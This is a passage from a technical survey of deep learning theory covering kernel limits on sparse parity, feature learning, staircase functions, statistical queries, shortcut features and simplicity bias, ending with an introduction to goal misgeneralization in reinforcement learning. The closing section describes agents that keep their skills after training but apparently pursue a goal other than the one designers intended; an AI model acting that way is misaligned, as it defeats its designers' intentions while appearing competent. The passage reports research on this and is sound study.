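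A kernel does well on a task if most of the target lies in the leading eigenfunctions, a property that Canatar and colleagues call task-model alignment. They compared two tasks on MNIST, telling 0s from 1s and telling 8s from 9s. The kernel's eigenvalues were nearly the same for both, but more of the target lay in the leading eigenfunctions for 0s and 1s, and the error on that task fell faster as they added examples. Their formula predicted both learning curves closely.

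### Counting parities

Sparse parity, where the label is the product of k of the d inputs, shows how badly a kernel can do without alignment. Simon and colleagues note that parities are the eigenfunctions of every rotation-invariant kernel, including the tangent kernel of a fully connected network. If the network's initial weights are random, then in the limit of large width, shuffling the input positions doesn't change this kernel. Shuffling turns any parity of k inputs into any other, so all k-parities have the same eigenvalue.

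There are C(d, k) k-parities on d inputs, one for each choice of k inputs. The shares of all functions add up to at most n, and the k-parities have equal shares, so the kernel can learn at most a fraction n/C(d, k) of the correct parity. The labels can't increase that parity's share, because the kernel's features are fixed before any labels are used.

| Inputs (d) | Relevant inputs (k) | Possible k-parities | Random examples that almost always identify the right one |
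|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 4,060 | About 20 |
| 50 | 5 | 2,118,760 | About 30 |

The third column gives the order of magnitude of the number of examples the kernel needs. With 30 inputs and 2,030 examples, the kernel has learned at most half of the correct 3-parity. Even if 3-parities were its only eigenfunctions, Canatar and colleagues' formula for equal eigenvalues gives an average squared error of 1 − n/4,060 after n examples, compared with an error of 1 for always answering 0. The error would fall linearly with n, without a sudden drop when the kernel identifies the correct parity.

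The kernel can fit every parity, so lack of expressivity isn't the cause. Lists of +1s and −1s of the same length all lie on one sphere, and Jacot and colleagues proved that on a sphere the limiting kernel of a network with at least one hidden layer and a non-polynomial activation is positive definite. A positive definite kernel can fit any labels on any set of distinct inputs. A very short program computes a 5-parity, so the example also suggests that claim B from the section on parameter volume fails for very wide networks.

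This counting gives no useful bound for the parity of all d inputs, because there is only one such function. Simon and colleagues covered that case with an earlier result on the order of the eigenvalues. Flipping one random input changes a k-parity with probability k/d, so parities of more inputs have higher frequency. Among parities of an odd number of inputs, the eigenvalue never rises with k. If d is odd, the full parity therefore has the smallest share of the 2^(d−1) parities in this group. For 31 inputs, learning half of it takes at least 2²⁹ examples, or more than 500 million.

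Trained networks can need far fewer examples when they change their features. *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning* (Göring, Nam and colleagues, 2025) compares the infinite-width kernel with a network of 512 hidden units on the parity of four inputs out of 35, which can be chosen in 52,360 ways. The kernel improved slowly and smoothly with more data, while the network began to learn the parity abruptly between 100 and 1,000 examples.

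### Dimension complexity

If we knew which three inputs mattered, we could solve the problem by using their product as the only feature. But we have to choose the features in advance, and it is hard to find ones that work for every parity that might be correct.

The dimension complexity of a set of functions is the smallest number of fixed features that can represent all of them linearly. Each function has its own weights, and for yes-or-no labels the weighted sum of the features must have the right sign on every input. Kamath, Montasser and Srebro (2020), in *Approximate is Good Enough*, also define a version in which the sum must equal the function's value exactly. The number of features needed is then the rank of the table of the functions' values, with one row for each function and one column for each input.

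With two inputs there are four parities: the constant 1, x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂. Their rows in the table are orthogonal, so the rank is 4. With d inputs there are 2ᵈ orthogonal rows, so an exact representation needs 2ᵈ features. The number of features still grows exponentially if only the sign has to be correct. *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* (Barzilai, 2026) gives the dimension complexity of parities as at least 2^(cd) for some constant c > 0, and contrasts this with Gaussian elimination, which learns parities efficiently.

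However, learning doesn't require an exact representation. Kamath and colleagues constructed a set of functions on n bits whose dimension complexity is at least exponential in n^(1/4). Yet on the order of n⁴ random features are enough to approximate any function in the set to a fixed accuracy. A large dimension complexity is therefore weaker evidence against kernels than it first appears.

For parities, approximation helps much less if we measure squared error. The best linear fit with p features captures at most p/N of each function, on average over N orthogonal functions. Any million features would therefore leave an average squared error of at least 53% on the 2,118,760 parities of five inputs out of 50. The same limit applies to kernels with infinitely many features, because after n examples their prediction is a combination of only n functions.

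Squared error can overstate the failure, because a prediction of 0.1 has the right sign for a label of +1 but a squared error of 0.81. Kamath and colleagues warn that using the same technique to prove an equally strong limit on classification error would resolve a long-standing question about Boolean circuits.

Training a whole network with gradient descent doesn't automatically avoid these limits. *The Power of Random Features and the Limits of Distribution-Free Gradient Descent* (2025) shows that if gradient descent has to succeed for every input distribution, learning reduces, in the average case, to fitting a linear combination of random features. Barzilai's new result shows that a two-layer network can learn some classes for every input distribution more efficiently than their dimension complexity would suggest. The two results are compatible because dimension complexity concerns the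 exact representation of every function in the class.

### How well kernels describe real networks

Kernel theory makes some accurate predictions about ordinary networks. Simon and colleagues trained networks with four hidden layers of 500 units on artificial tasks and on two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10. The errors closely matched the theory for infinite width, and in one experiment the match remained good down to a width of 20 units.

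The theory also explains why networks given different amounts of data often have almost the same test error early in training. At that stage, the number of training steps limits which components the network has learned. Later, the number of examples becomes the limit, and the error curves separate. Simon and colleagues reproduced this pattern with a kernel on MNIST and compared it with a standard convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

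Kernels are less accurate than the best image classifiers. Chizat and colleagues trained widened versions of two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, once normally and once with an output scale of 10⁷ that kept them in the lazy regime.

| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, lazy | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| ResNet-18, lazy | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| VGG-11, normal | 99.9% | 89.7% |
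| ResNet-18, normal | 99.4% | 91.0% |

These gaps of 28 and 34 percentage points exaggerate the disadvantage of fixed features. The lazy networks didn't even fit their training data, which Chizat and colleagues attribute to poor conditioning, meaning that the eigenvalues are so unequal that some components train extremely slowly. They cite another method with fixed random features that reached 84.2% accuracy. The normal ResNet still made about 43% fewer errors, but part of that difference may be because the other method didn't use data augmentation.

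*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) is by 14 theorists, including Jacot. They value linearized networks because theory can solve them and because they reproduce scaling laws, the regular decline of error as data or model size grows. They also cite evidence that language models stay close to the linearized regime during fine-tuning, further training that adapts a finished model to a particular use. But they say that kernel theory often overestimates how many examples real networks need. They take the lack of feature learning as a sign that the infinite-width limit behind the tangent kernel is the wrong one to study. Many theorists now use the 1/m scaling instead, under which even infinitely wide networks can change their features.

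## Feature learning and what gradient descent can reach

A network that changes its features during training can learn sparse parity with far fewer units than any fixed set of features would need. It has to find the relevant inputs from the gradient alone. The gradient usually carries only a weak signal about which inputs matter, and the strength of that signal largely determines how many examples and training steps the network needs.

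### The first gradient

Barak and colleagues explain this signal using a single ReLU unit whose weights all start at 1. The unit outputs ReLU(x₁ + … + x_d), and the loss is −y times this output, where y is the correct label. Gradient descent then changes weight i in proportion to

gᵢ = average of y · xᵢ · 1[x₁ + … + x_d ≥ 0]

where the last factor is 1 if the sum of the inputs is at least zero and 0 otherwise.

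Suppose there are five uniformly random inputs and the label is y = x₁x₂. For the first weight, y · x₁ = x₂, because x₁² = 1. A single input agrees with the sign of the sum fairly often, and the average is g₁ = 3/16. For the third weight, which is irrelevant, y · x₃ = x₁x₂x₃. This product is more weakly correlated with that sign, and g₃ = −1/16. The two relevant weights therefore grow while the other three shrink.

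Relevant weights also stand out with longer parities. Multiplying the label by a relevant input leaves a product of k − 1 inputs, while multiplying it by an irrelevant one gives a product of k + 1. The shorter product correlates more strongly with the unit's on-off pattern, and Barak and colleagues call the difference a Fourier gap. With these initial weights, the gap shrinks in proportion to d^(−(k−1)/2).

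With 51 inputs, four of them relevant, the average is about −0.0011 for a relevant weight and 0.00007 for an irrelevant one. The relevant weights shrink in this case, but change about 16 times as much as the others. Each example contributes −1, 0 or 1 to the average, so a batch of 380,000 examples only reduces the noise to the size of the signal. Halving the signal quadruples the number of examples needed, so a signal of d^(−(k−1)/2) requires on the order of d^(k−1) examples.

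Computing the parity of k out of d inputs takes more than one ReLU unit, but a modest hidden layer is enough. For even k, Barak and colleagues prove that SGD learns this parity with a two-layer network whose width depends on k and the desired accuracy but not on d. The proof uses initial weights of +1 or −1 and batches of about dᵏ examples, large enough for one gradient step to reveal the relevant inputs.

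### Progress during the plateau

Networks also learn sparse parities under more ordinary conditions. Barak and colleagues trained 15 kinds of network on parities of two to four inputs out of 10, 20 or 30, with fresh examples at every step and batch sizes from 1 to 1,024. For every combination, at least one of the four learning rates they tried succeeded within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 runs.

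In most of these runs, accuracy stayed at chance for a long time and then rose quickly to 100%. Other results suggest that the networks were not finding the right subset by random search, though the sudden rise resembles one. A random search would sometimes succeed almost immediately, but none of a million runs did. The time to success also depended mostly on the initial weights and little on which examples the network received. Widening the network eventually stopped speeding up learning, whereas a random search would keep getting faster with more parallel attempts.

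A simplified network from the same work shows how steady progress can leave accuracy unchanged. The inputs form k blocks, each with one relevant input, and the network multiplies k weighted sums, one per block. All weights start at 1. The average gradient does not change the irrelevant weights, while each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other relevant weights. For k = 3, each relevant weight w satisfies dw/dt = w², so w = 1/(1 − t). The table gives approximate accuracies for blocks of 100 inputs.

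| Time (t) | Relevant weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50.2% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 52.8% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 66% |
| 0.967 | 30 | 99.6% |

In each block, the combined effect of the 99 other weights is typically about 10, which obscures the effect of the relevant weight, so the relevant weights grow fivefold before accuracy rises by three percentage points. Barak and colleagues found that in ordinary networks, the largest change in any weight since initialization grew steadily throughout the plateau.

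When Göring and colleagues treated the hidden units in their mean-field model as independent draws from one distribution, the theory predicted roughly when the plateau would end but badly underestimated how fast the error would then fall. They attribute the faster fall to a feedback effect. Units that happen to be slightly better aligned with the relevant inputs receive larger updates, which improves their alignment further. As these few units reduce the error, the others receive smaller gradients and weight decay dominates their updates. A modified theory that lets the typical weight size differ between inputs matched the trained networks closely.

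### Width, examples and steps

On uniformly random inputs, the clearest advantage of learned features over fixed ones is that they need less width. Suppose we combine D fixed features using weights of norm at most R, with the features scaled so that the feature vector has length at most 1. Barak and colleagues show that if DR² is less than ε² times the number of k-parities, then the expected hinge loss is above 1 − ε for at least one parity. (The hinge loss is max(0, 1 − y × output), so always answering 0 gives a loss of 1.) For parities of five inputs out of 50, 5,000 features with a weight norm of 10 must have an expected loss above 0.5 on at least one parity. A network that learns its features can have the same small width however many irrelevant inputs there are.

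The savings in examples are smaller if the network sees each example only once. Gradient descent then needs about d^(k−1) examples, a factor of d fewer than kernels, which need on the order of dᵏ. Networks that reuse examples can succeed with far fewer than dᵏ, but Barak and colleagues often observed grokking when they did. Training still takes many steps, and with d = 50 inputs, going from k = 3 to k = 5 multiplies d^(k−1) by 2,500.

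Finding a parity can also require a wider network than representing it. Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, analyze an idealized learner that receives noisy gradients and cannot change its hidden weights when every measured gradient is zero. For fixed k, and ignoring logarithmic factors, they find that

effective width × number of examples ≈ d^(k−1)

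where effective width counts hidden units that respond in substantially different ways. The trade-off arises because a unit that reads only s of the inputs has a stronger signal, proportional to s^(−(k−1)/2). But the network then needs about (d/s)^(k−1) such units, so that for each relevant input, some unit reads the other k − 1. Extra width can therefore be useful during training even when the final solution doesn't need it.

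### Staircases and leap complexity

The cost falls sharply if the target gives partial credit for finding some of the relevant inputs. Compare two targets:

- x₁x₂x₃
- x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

The second, called a staircase function, outputs a number rather than a yes-or-no label. As before, the change in weight i depends on the average of y · xᵢ multiplied by a function of the unit's total input.

For the staircase, y · x₁ = 1 + x₂ + x₂x₃, and the constant 1 gives the first weight a strong signal from the start. For the second weight, y · x₂ contains the term x₁, which at first correlates only weakly with the unit's response. Once the first weight is large, x₁ strongly affects that response, so the second weight also gets a strong signal. The third weight then gets a strong signal from the term x₁x₂ in the same way. With x₁x₂x₃ alone, every relevant weight starts with a signal of only about 1/d,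 and no weight grows early to strengthen the signals for the others.

*SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) generalizes this with leap complexity, which is defined for a target written as a sum of products of inputs. If the products are added one at a time, the leap is the largest number of new inputs that any product introduces, using the order that makes this number smallest. For example, x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇ introduces one input, then two, then four, so its leap is 4.

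They conjecture that SGD needs about d^(L−1) steps for a target of leap L, and never fewer than about d. Each step uses a new example, so SGD needs the same number of examples. Kernels need about d^D examples, where D is the size of the largest product, even if the target also contains smaller products. The table gives these orders of magnitude for 100 inputs, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

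| Target | Leap | SGD steps | Kernel examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 4 | 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 |
| x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 2 | 100 | 100,000,000 |

The conjecture assumes that inputs are uniform or Gaussian and that the number of relevant inputs stays fixed as d grows. It allows exceptions for a few special choices of coefficients. Abbe and colleagues prove a version for some targets on Gaussian inputs, using two-layer networks whose hidden layer is trained first, with its weights kept within bounds. They also ran ordinary SGD on a target built from products of 1, 5, 9 and 14 of its 100 inputs. The network learned the products from smallest to largest, with a plateau before each new group of inputs.

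The staircase needs a longer formula than x₁x₂x₃, yet SGD learns it in about a hundredth of the steps. A function with a longer description can therefore take fewer training steps to learn.

Kernel methods can also exploit staircases if the kernel adapts to the data. Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Iteratively reweighted kernel machines efficiently learn sparse functions*, fit a kernel, measure how strongly its predictions respond to each input, rescale the inputs accordingly, and fit the kernel again to fresh data. On x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂x₃ with 200 inputs, the first fit predicted poorly, but about 24 examples were enough for it to identify the three relevant inputs.

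For uniform inputs, Zhu and colleagues prove that repeating this procedure learns sparse targets of leap L from about d^(L−1/2) examples. Compared with Abbe and colleagues' figures for neural networks, this is fewer examples by a factor of √d when L = 1 and more by the same factor when L is larger. In their experiments, the reweighted kernel usually did better than neural networks and otherwise did about as well. The limits on fixed features don't apply here, because the reweighting depends on the labels. Since this kernel method can also learn staircases, success on them isn't evidence of an ability unique to neural networks or to gradient descent.

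### Learning one layer at a time

Staircases can also show what depth contributes to learning. Telgarsky's depth separation concerned only which functions a network can represent. In *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, Ren, Wang and Lee (2026) prove a separation that also covers learning.

Their targets are hierarchical staircases, in which each long product combines a few shorter ones that also appear in the target. With eight inputs, one such function is a weighted sum of three parts:

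- x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₅x₆ + x₇x₈
- x₁x₂x₃x₄ + x₅x₆x₇x₈
- x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇x₈

A deep network can learn the pairs in its first layer, multiply them into products of four in the next, and continue upwards. Each layer combines the features found so far and keeps the combinations that appear in the target. With 1,024 inputs, this kind of function has ten levels and 1,023 products. There are about 2.1 million candidates to test at each layer, compared with 2¹⁰²⁴ possible products in a search without the hierarchy. Ren and colleagues prove that the network size, number of examples and running time all grow only polynomially.

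Networks with a fixed number of layers can't even approximate these functions well when d is large, if the networks have polynomial width, suitably bounded weights and smooth activations such as tanh or GELU. This is because low-degree polynomials can approximate any such network, but at least a third of each function's variance comes from products of √d or more inputs.

The result applies to uniformly random inputs, and the limit on shallow networks doesn't cover ReLUs. The deep network trains one layer at a time with coordinate descent, which adjusts one weight at a time, so the theorem doesn't show that ordinary SGD on all layers together would succeed.

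### Statistical queries and Gaussian elimination

No algorithm that learns only from noisy averages can learn long parities without smaller products as a guide. The statistical query model makes this precise. In the version used in *A Separation Between Distribution-Free SQ Learning and Dimension Complexity* (Patel, 2026), the algorithm chooses a function Φ(x, y) with values between −1 and 1 and receives the average of Φ over the data, with an error of up to τ. Gradient descent is similar because each gradient is an average over a batch, which differs from the true average by some sampling error.

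Suppose the label is the parity of an unknown subset of 100 inputs. The average of Φ depends on the subset only through the correlation between its parity and some function with values between −1 and 1. Parities are uncorrelated with each other, so the squares of this function's correlations with all 2¹⁰⁰ parities add up to at most 1, and at most 1/τ² parities can have a correlation above τ. For all the others, the same answer is within the permitted error τ, so that answer doesn't help tell them apart. If τ = 0.01, a query rules out at most 10,000 of the 1.3 × 10³⁰ subsets, and the algorithm may need about 10²⁶ queries.

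Gaussian elimination avoids this limit because it uses each example as an exact equation about the subset. Averaging over examples destroys these equations. But elimination depends on correct labels, because an error in one label spreads to every equation derived from it. Barak and colleagues report that researchers believe any algorithm needs at least d^(ck) steps to learn sparse parity, for some constant c > 0, even with a very low rate of label errors.

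The link between statistical queries and SGD is only approximate, because SGD with a batch of one uses individual examples rather than only averages. Barzilai points out that highly specialized networks can simulate Gaussian elimination during training and so learn parities efficiently. Researchers don't expect the networks used in practice to do this.

The counting argument also requires the subset to be unknown. The parity of all the inputs is a single known function, so an algorithm could output it without any queries. Abbe and colleagues cite a proof that a network can learn this function when the network's initial weights are random signs, but the result doesn't necessarily extend to Gaussian initial weights.

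### Noisy labels and larger training sets

Gradient training can tolerate wrong labels, but the number of examples affects it in ways these lower bounds don't predict. In Paren's experiments, half of each input's bits are relevant and a fixed share of labels is correct. Larger training sets increased both the Transformer's advantage with wrong labels and the perceptron's advantage on longer parities, which the first section described.

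With correct labels and 10,000 training steps, the perceptron benefited from more data, reliably learning parities on 16 bits from 8,000 examples and on 22 bits from 80,000. The Transformer did best with 8,000 examples and got worse with more. The table shows the Transformer's accuracy on 18 bits, both with 10,000 steps and with steps proportional to the number of examples.

| Training examples | Training, 10,000 steps | Test, 10,000 steps | Training, scaled steps | Test, scaled steps |
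|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% | 53.7% | 81.7% | 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% | 86.7% | 70.5% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% | 54.9% | 79.2% | 61.0% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% | 100% | 100% |

With 80,000 examples and 10,000 steps, the Transformer failed to fit its training set, so the problem was slow optimization rather than overfitting. With 100,000 steps, it learned the parity perfectly. Both schedules use 10,000 steps at 8,000 examples, so the five-point difference in test accuracy there gives some idea of the variation between runs.

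Training for more steps did not entirely remove the slowdown. On 22 bits, the Transformer reached 90.4% training accuracy with 24,000 examples but only 77.1% with 240,000, despite taking ten times as many steps. Training on a tenth of the data for most of the run and then switching to the full set helped. Paren suggests that more varied data may weaken the gradient signal relative to its noise, but does not test this. The Transformer had about 35 times as many parameters as the perceptron. All runs used variants of the Adam optimizer, so plain SGD might behave differently.

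### Learning under every input distribution

The theoretical advantages of learned features described so far all assume uniform or Gaussian inputs. The proofs rely on this assumption because the input distribution determines how strongly products of inputs correlate. In 2026, Feldman, Kamath and Srebro asked whether the advantage survives if the network must succeed under every input distribution. Specifically, they asked whether any natural network that does so must take at least about as much time as the task's dimension complexity, which is the number of fixed features needed to represent every possible target.

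Barzilai answered no in October 2026, using a set of functions that Patel had studied the month before. The input has m blocks of m² bits, or m³ bits in total. The target checks one condition in each block, such as "bit 1 is on and bit 2 is off", and outputs +1 if at least one block meets its condition. A 2010 result of Razborov and Sherstov implies that representing all these functions takes at least 2^(cm) fixed features, for some constant c > 0.

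Patel showed that a statistical query algorithm can learn them with far fewer queries, about 2^(m^(2/3)), ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. If the target outputs +1 about half the time, at least one of the m conditions must hold on at least 1/(3m) of the inputs. That condition never holds when the correct output is −1, so it predicts the label slightly better than chance. Patel's algorithm searches each block for such a condition, then uses boosting to combine many weak predictors into an accurate one.

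Barzilai obtained a similar bound for a two-layer ReLU network. The hidden units form m groups, and each group reads one block along with the negations of its bits. Training has two stages:

1. The hidden weights take a single gradient step, which uses only the sign of each gradient. Random noise in the biases makes each unit respond to a random selection of the examples.
2. The hidden weights then stay fixed while SGD trains the output weights. This is a convex problem, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a bad local minimum.

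By chance, some units respond only to a few examples labeled +1, all of which meet the condition in the unit's block. The gradient step adds 1 to the weight of each bit value that occurs in these examples. For a new block, the unit's total input is then a constant, minus 1 for each bit value in the block that occurred in none of these examples, plus a small random term.

Suppose the condition is "bit 1 is on and bit 2 is off" and the unit responded to examples whose blocks were 1011 and 1001. The values that never occurred are bit 1 off, bit 2 on and bit 4 off. The block 1100 has two of these values, and it does fail the condition. But 1000 also has one, because bit 4 is off, even though it meets the condition. A unit that responded to more examples would count fewer harmless values, but such units are rarer, so the network must be wider. Barzilai proves that the output layer can combine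 enough counters to approximate the target, and that the best balance gives

examples × parameters ≤ exp(C · m^(2/3) · log²(m/ε))

where ε is the permitted error rate and C is a constant. This product also limits the running time, up to a constant factor. The proof doesn't assume anything about correlations between inputs, because the units build their counters from whatever examples they receive. The hyperparameters don't depend on the input distribution either.

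If we set the unknown constants and ε to 1, the separation appears only when m exceeds about 24 million, the point at which m^(2/3) log² m falls below m. The running time still grows faster than any polynomial in the input length. The network's wiring matches the blocks, so training doesn't have to discover them. The comparison also requires the fixed features to represent every function exactly, while the network may make some errors.

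*VALG* (2026) gives a formal version of Feldman and coauthors' question for a fully connected ReLU network trained with SGD. Barzilai's theorem doesn't directly settle that version, because its network is not fully connected and the first stage of training uses the signs of gradients and added noise. Barzilai lists ordinary SGD without added noise as a natural next question.

### Changed features and better features

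Features can change a great deal without becoming more useful. In *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, Göring, London and colleagues (2025) tested whether standard measures of feature learning predict how well a network generalizes. They trained networks on correct labels and on shuffled labels, which contain no pattern that generalizes. On CIFAR-10, the tangent kernel of a convolutional network changed by similar amounts under correct and shuffled labels.

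On staircase functions, the kernel changed more with correct labels than with shuffled ones once there were about 3,000 examples. Rescaling the network's output removed this difference but barely changed the test error. A measure based on the last layer's features didn't distinguish correct labels from shuffled ones on either task.

Göring and colleagues therefore suggest judging features by how much the trained network improves on its own tangent kernel. By this standard, the value of feature learning depends heavily on the task. On staircase functions, networks beat their kernels by orders of magnitude after about 1,000 examples. On CIFAR-10, a residual network and its kernel had similar errors up to about 10,000 examples.

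### The low-hanging fruit argument

Gradient descent learns staircases easily because each part of the solution reduces the loss soon after the network learns it. *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape*, a 2023 research write-up, generalizes this into a claim about which solutions training tends to find. If two circuits each need ten correct parameters and each reduces the loss independently, training can find them one after the other. An algorithm that doesn't reduce the loss until many parameters are all correct is much harder to find.

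We can illustrate this by pretending that every parameter has two possible values and that training finds the right ones by guessing. Finding ten correct values and then another ten takes up to 2 × 2¹⁰ = 2,048 guesses. Finding 15 at once takes up to 2¹⁵ = 32,768. The second solution is simpler because it specifies 15 parameters instead of 20, but finding it takes up to 16 times as many guesses. Gradient descent doesn't guess like this, as the parity experiments showed, but the step counts for parities and staircases follow a similar pattern.

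If the argument is right, training should produce collections of partial solutions more often than we would expect from a preference for short programs, and it should favour parallel circuits over long chains of dependent steps. Long chains are still possible when each new step improves on the earlier ones, as in Ren and colleagues' deep networks.

To test the idea, the researchers modified MNIST so that every image contained both a handwritten digit and a pattern with the same label. A network could use either one to classify the image. The researchers designed the two tasks to be about equally complex, and the network learned both at similar rates.

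They then moved the trained weights in a direction that preserved the digit circuit and disabled the pattern circuit. The combined loss rose, so the second solution wasn't redundant, although the loss stayed about ten times lower than that of the disabled circuit. A simple calculation gives a similar ratio. If each circuit classifies 90% of images with certainty and assigns equal probability to all ten classes on the rest, its loss is 0.1 × ln 10 ≈ 0.23. If the two circuits' hard images are independent, only 1% of images are hard for both, and the combined loss is about 0.023. The network can therefore reduce its loss by learning one solution even after it has learned the other.

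The loss landscape looked like sloped canyons that meet at the solution with both circuits. The researchers had expected to find directions in which the network could lose one circuit without increasing the loss. The slopes help explain how SGD can learn circuits in sequence, since on a flat canyon floor no gradient would move it further after it learned the first.

The second test case, a network trained on modular addition, fits the argument less well. Its circuits formed over time, but two or three often appeared almost together, which would be unlikely if training picked up independent circuits one by one. The number of parameters is also only a rough guide to difficulty, because the shape of the loss around a circuit affects how easily training finds it.

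The MNIST test supports the prediction that networks learn several solutions of similar difficulty. It doesn't test the stronger claim that training is more likely to find a solution made of two easy parts than a simpler whole, because neither solution was a simpler, indivisible alternative to the other. The staircase results come closer to testing this claim, but they compare how hard different targets are to learn. A direct test would need both kinds of solution to fit the same training data.

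## From shortcut features to unintended goals

When two features of the input both predict the training labels, a network can use either one, and we can only tell which by testing it on data where the features disagree. Networks often rely on the feature that is easier to learn. That feature is called a shortcut if it predicts the label in training but not reliably elsewhere. Similarly, an agent can learn to pursue a goal that earned full reward in training but isn't the one its designers intended.

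### Networks that ignore half the picture

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built a data set by placing MNIST digits above CIFAR-10 photographs. Every image in one class showed a 0 above a car, and every image in the other showed a 1 above a truck. Either half is enough, or nearly enough, to identify the class. A network trained on the photographs alone classified 95.4% of them correctly.

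Four standard convolutional networks reached 100% accuracy on the combined images. To see which half the networks used, Shah and colleagues replaced one half of each test image with the same half of a randomly chosen image. They scored how well each network's outputs still separated the two classes, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Replacing the digits lowered the scores to between 0.50 and 0.52. Replacing the photographs left all four scores at 1.00, so the networks had made no use of the photographs. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) repeated the test with all ten digits and all ten kinds of photograph. The networks again relied mainly on the digits, and longer training didn't change this.

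Shah and colleagues also used artificial data, where they could define simplicity as the number of straight pieces in the boundary between the classes. A linear feature needs only one piece, because it is positive for one class and negative for the other. A slab feature needs more, because the classes alternate in stripes along it. When the data had one linear feature and 249 slab features, each of which predicted the class perfectly, the network used only the linear one.

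The number of training steps needed to learn each feature explains this choice better than the maximum-margin bias, which would favor a classifier that combined all 250 features because its margin would be much larger. In the simplest slab feature that Shah and colleagues analyze, examples labeled −1 have the value 0, and examples labeled +1 have the value +1 or −1 with equal probability. The average of label times feature is therefore zero, so the first gradient contains almost no information about the slab, but it contains a strong signal from the linear feature. Shah and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer becomes accurate within a constant number of steps, while its weights on the slab feature barely move from their initial values.

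Networks can rely on the simple feature even when it is less accurate. In another test, the linear feature was right 95% of the time and the slab features were always right. Networks trained without the linear feature reached 100% test accuracy. Networks trained with it scored about 95%, and scrambling it reduced their accuracy to chance. Their training accuracy was above 98%, so they had apparently memorized many of the examples that the linear feature got wrong.

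### The price of a feature in bits

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain the choice between features with a two-part code. Imagine sending the labels of a training set to someone who already has the inputs. We first send a model, and then whatever extra information the receiver needs to recover the labels from its predictions. The total length in bits is

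total = L(p) + sum over all examples of −log₂ p(y | x)

where L(p) is the description length of the model p, and p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the correct label y. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing, and a fifty-fifty guess costs one bit. We pay for the model once but pay for the labels with every example, so a longer model is worth sending only if there are enough examples for its better predictions to make up for its length.

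Each image in their experiments shows a red or green digit with a watermark, a strip of black and white pixels, along one edge. The task is to say whether the digit is at least 5. The images come from two sources. In the first, red digits are labeled "at least 5" and green digits "less than 5"; in the second, the colors are reversed. A model can tell the source from the watermark only if it has memorized which watermarks belong to which source.

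Suppose the first source supplies 75% of the images, and 15% of the labels don't match the digit. There are then three obvious models:

- Color alone is right 75% of the time, which costs 0.81 bits per label.
- Shape alone is right 85% of the time, which costs 0.61 bits per label.
- Color and watermark together are always right, which costs nothing per label.

If we assume that these models take 20, 400 and 20,000 bits to describe, the totals are as follows.

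| Training examples | Color | Shape | Color and watermark | Shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 831 | 1,010 | 20,000 | Color |
| 10,000 | 8,133 | 6,498 | 20,000 | Shape |
| 100,000 | 81,148 | 61,384 | 20,000 | Color and watermark |

Below about 100 examples, the shortest code lists the labels, because the color model would save fewer bits than the 20 it takes to describe. Color then gives the shortest code up to about 1,900 examples, shape up to about 32,000, and the watermark model beyond that.

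Only the shape model keeps its accuracy when the images come from new sources. The color model fails if the mix of sources changes, and the watermark model fails on watermarks it hasn't seen. More data therefore helps at first, by making the shortcut too inefficient, and later does harm, by making a complicated but unreliable feature efficient enough to learn. Marty and colleagues conclude that limiting data can sometimes act as regularization.

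To test this account on real networks, the researchers had to estimate L(p). They trained the same kind of network on larger and larger sets of data in which only one feature was informative. They then added up the extra bits needed to encode new labels before the network had fully learned the feature. A feature that the network learns from few examples therefore has a low estimated L(p).

Marty and colleagues then trained networks on data with competing features and recorded the training set size at which the networks switched from one feature to another. Across their settings, the correlation between predicted and observed switching points was 0.976. The networks switched to shape with less data when color was less reliable, and they needed more data to switch away from shape when there were more watermarks to memorize. They changed over gradually, while an ideal compressor would switch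 all at once. The experiments used small fully connected networks and simple images whose features the researchers could separate cleanly.

The same reasoning explains why the networks ignored the photographs. If both features predict the label perfectly, neither requires any extra bits to encode the labels, so more data never favors the more complicated one. The 95% accurate feature is harder to explain. It was uninformative for 10% of the examples, so relying on it takes about 4,000 extra bits to encode the labels of 40,000 examples. The compression account fits this result only if the slab features took at least 4,000 more bits to describe than this feature, which Shah and colleagues did not measure.

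### Keeping a skill but changing the goal

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards instead of labels. It observes its surroundings, takes actions, and receives a reward, which is a number that depends on what happens. Its policy is the function from observations to actions. Just as many functions can fit the same labels, many policies can earn the same reward in training.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) studies agents placed in a new environment after training. Goal misgeneralization occurs if an agent still acts capably there but earns little reward because it appears to pursue a different goal. This differs from a mistaken reward, where the agent scores highly on an objective the designers got wrong, and from a loss of skill, where the agent no longer does anything sensible.

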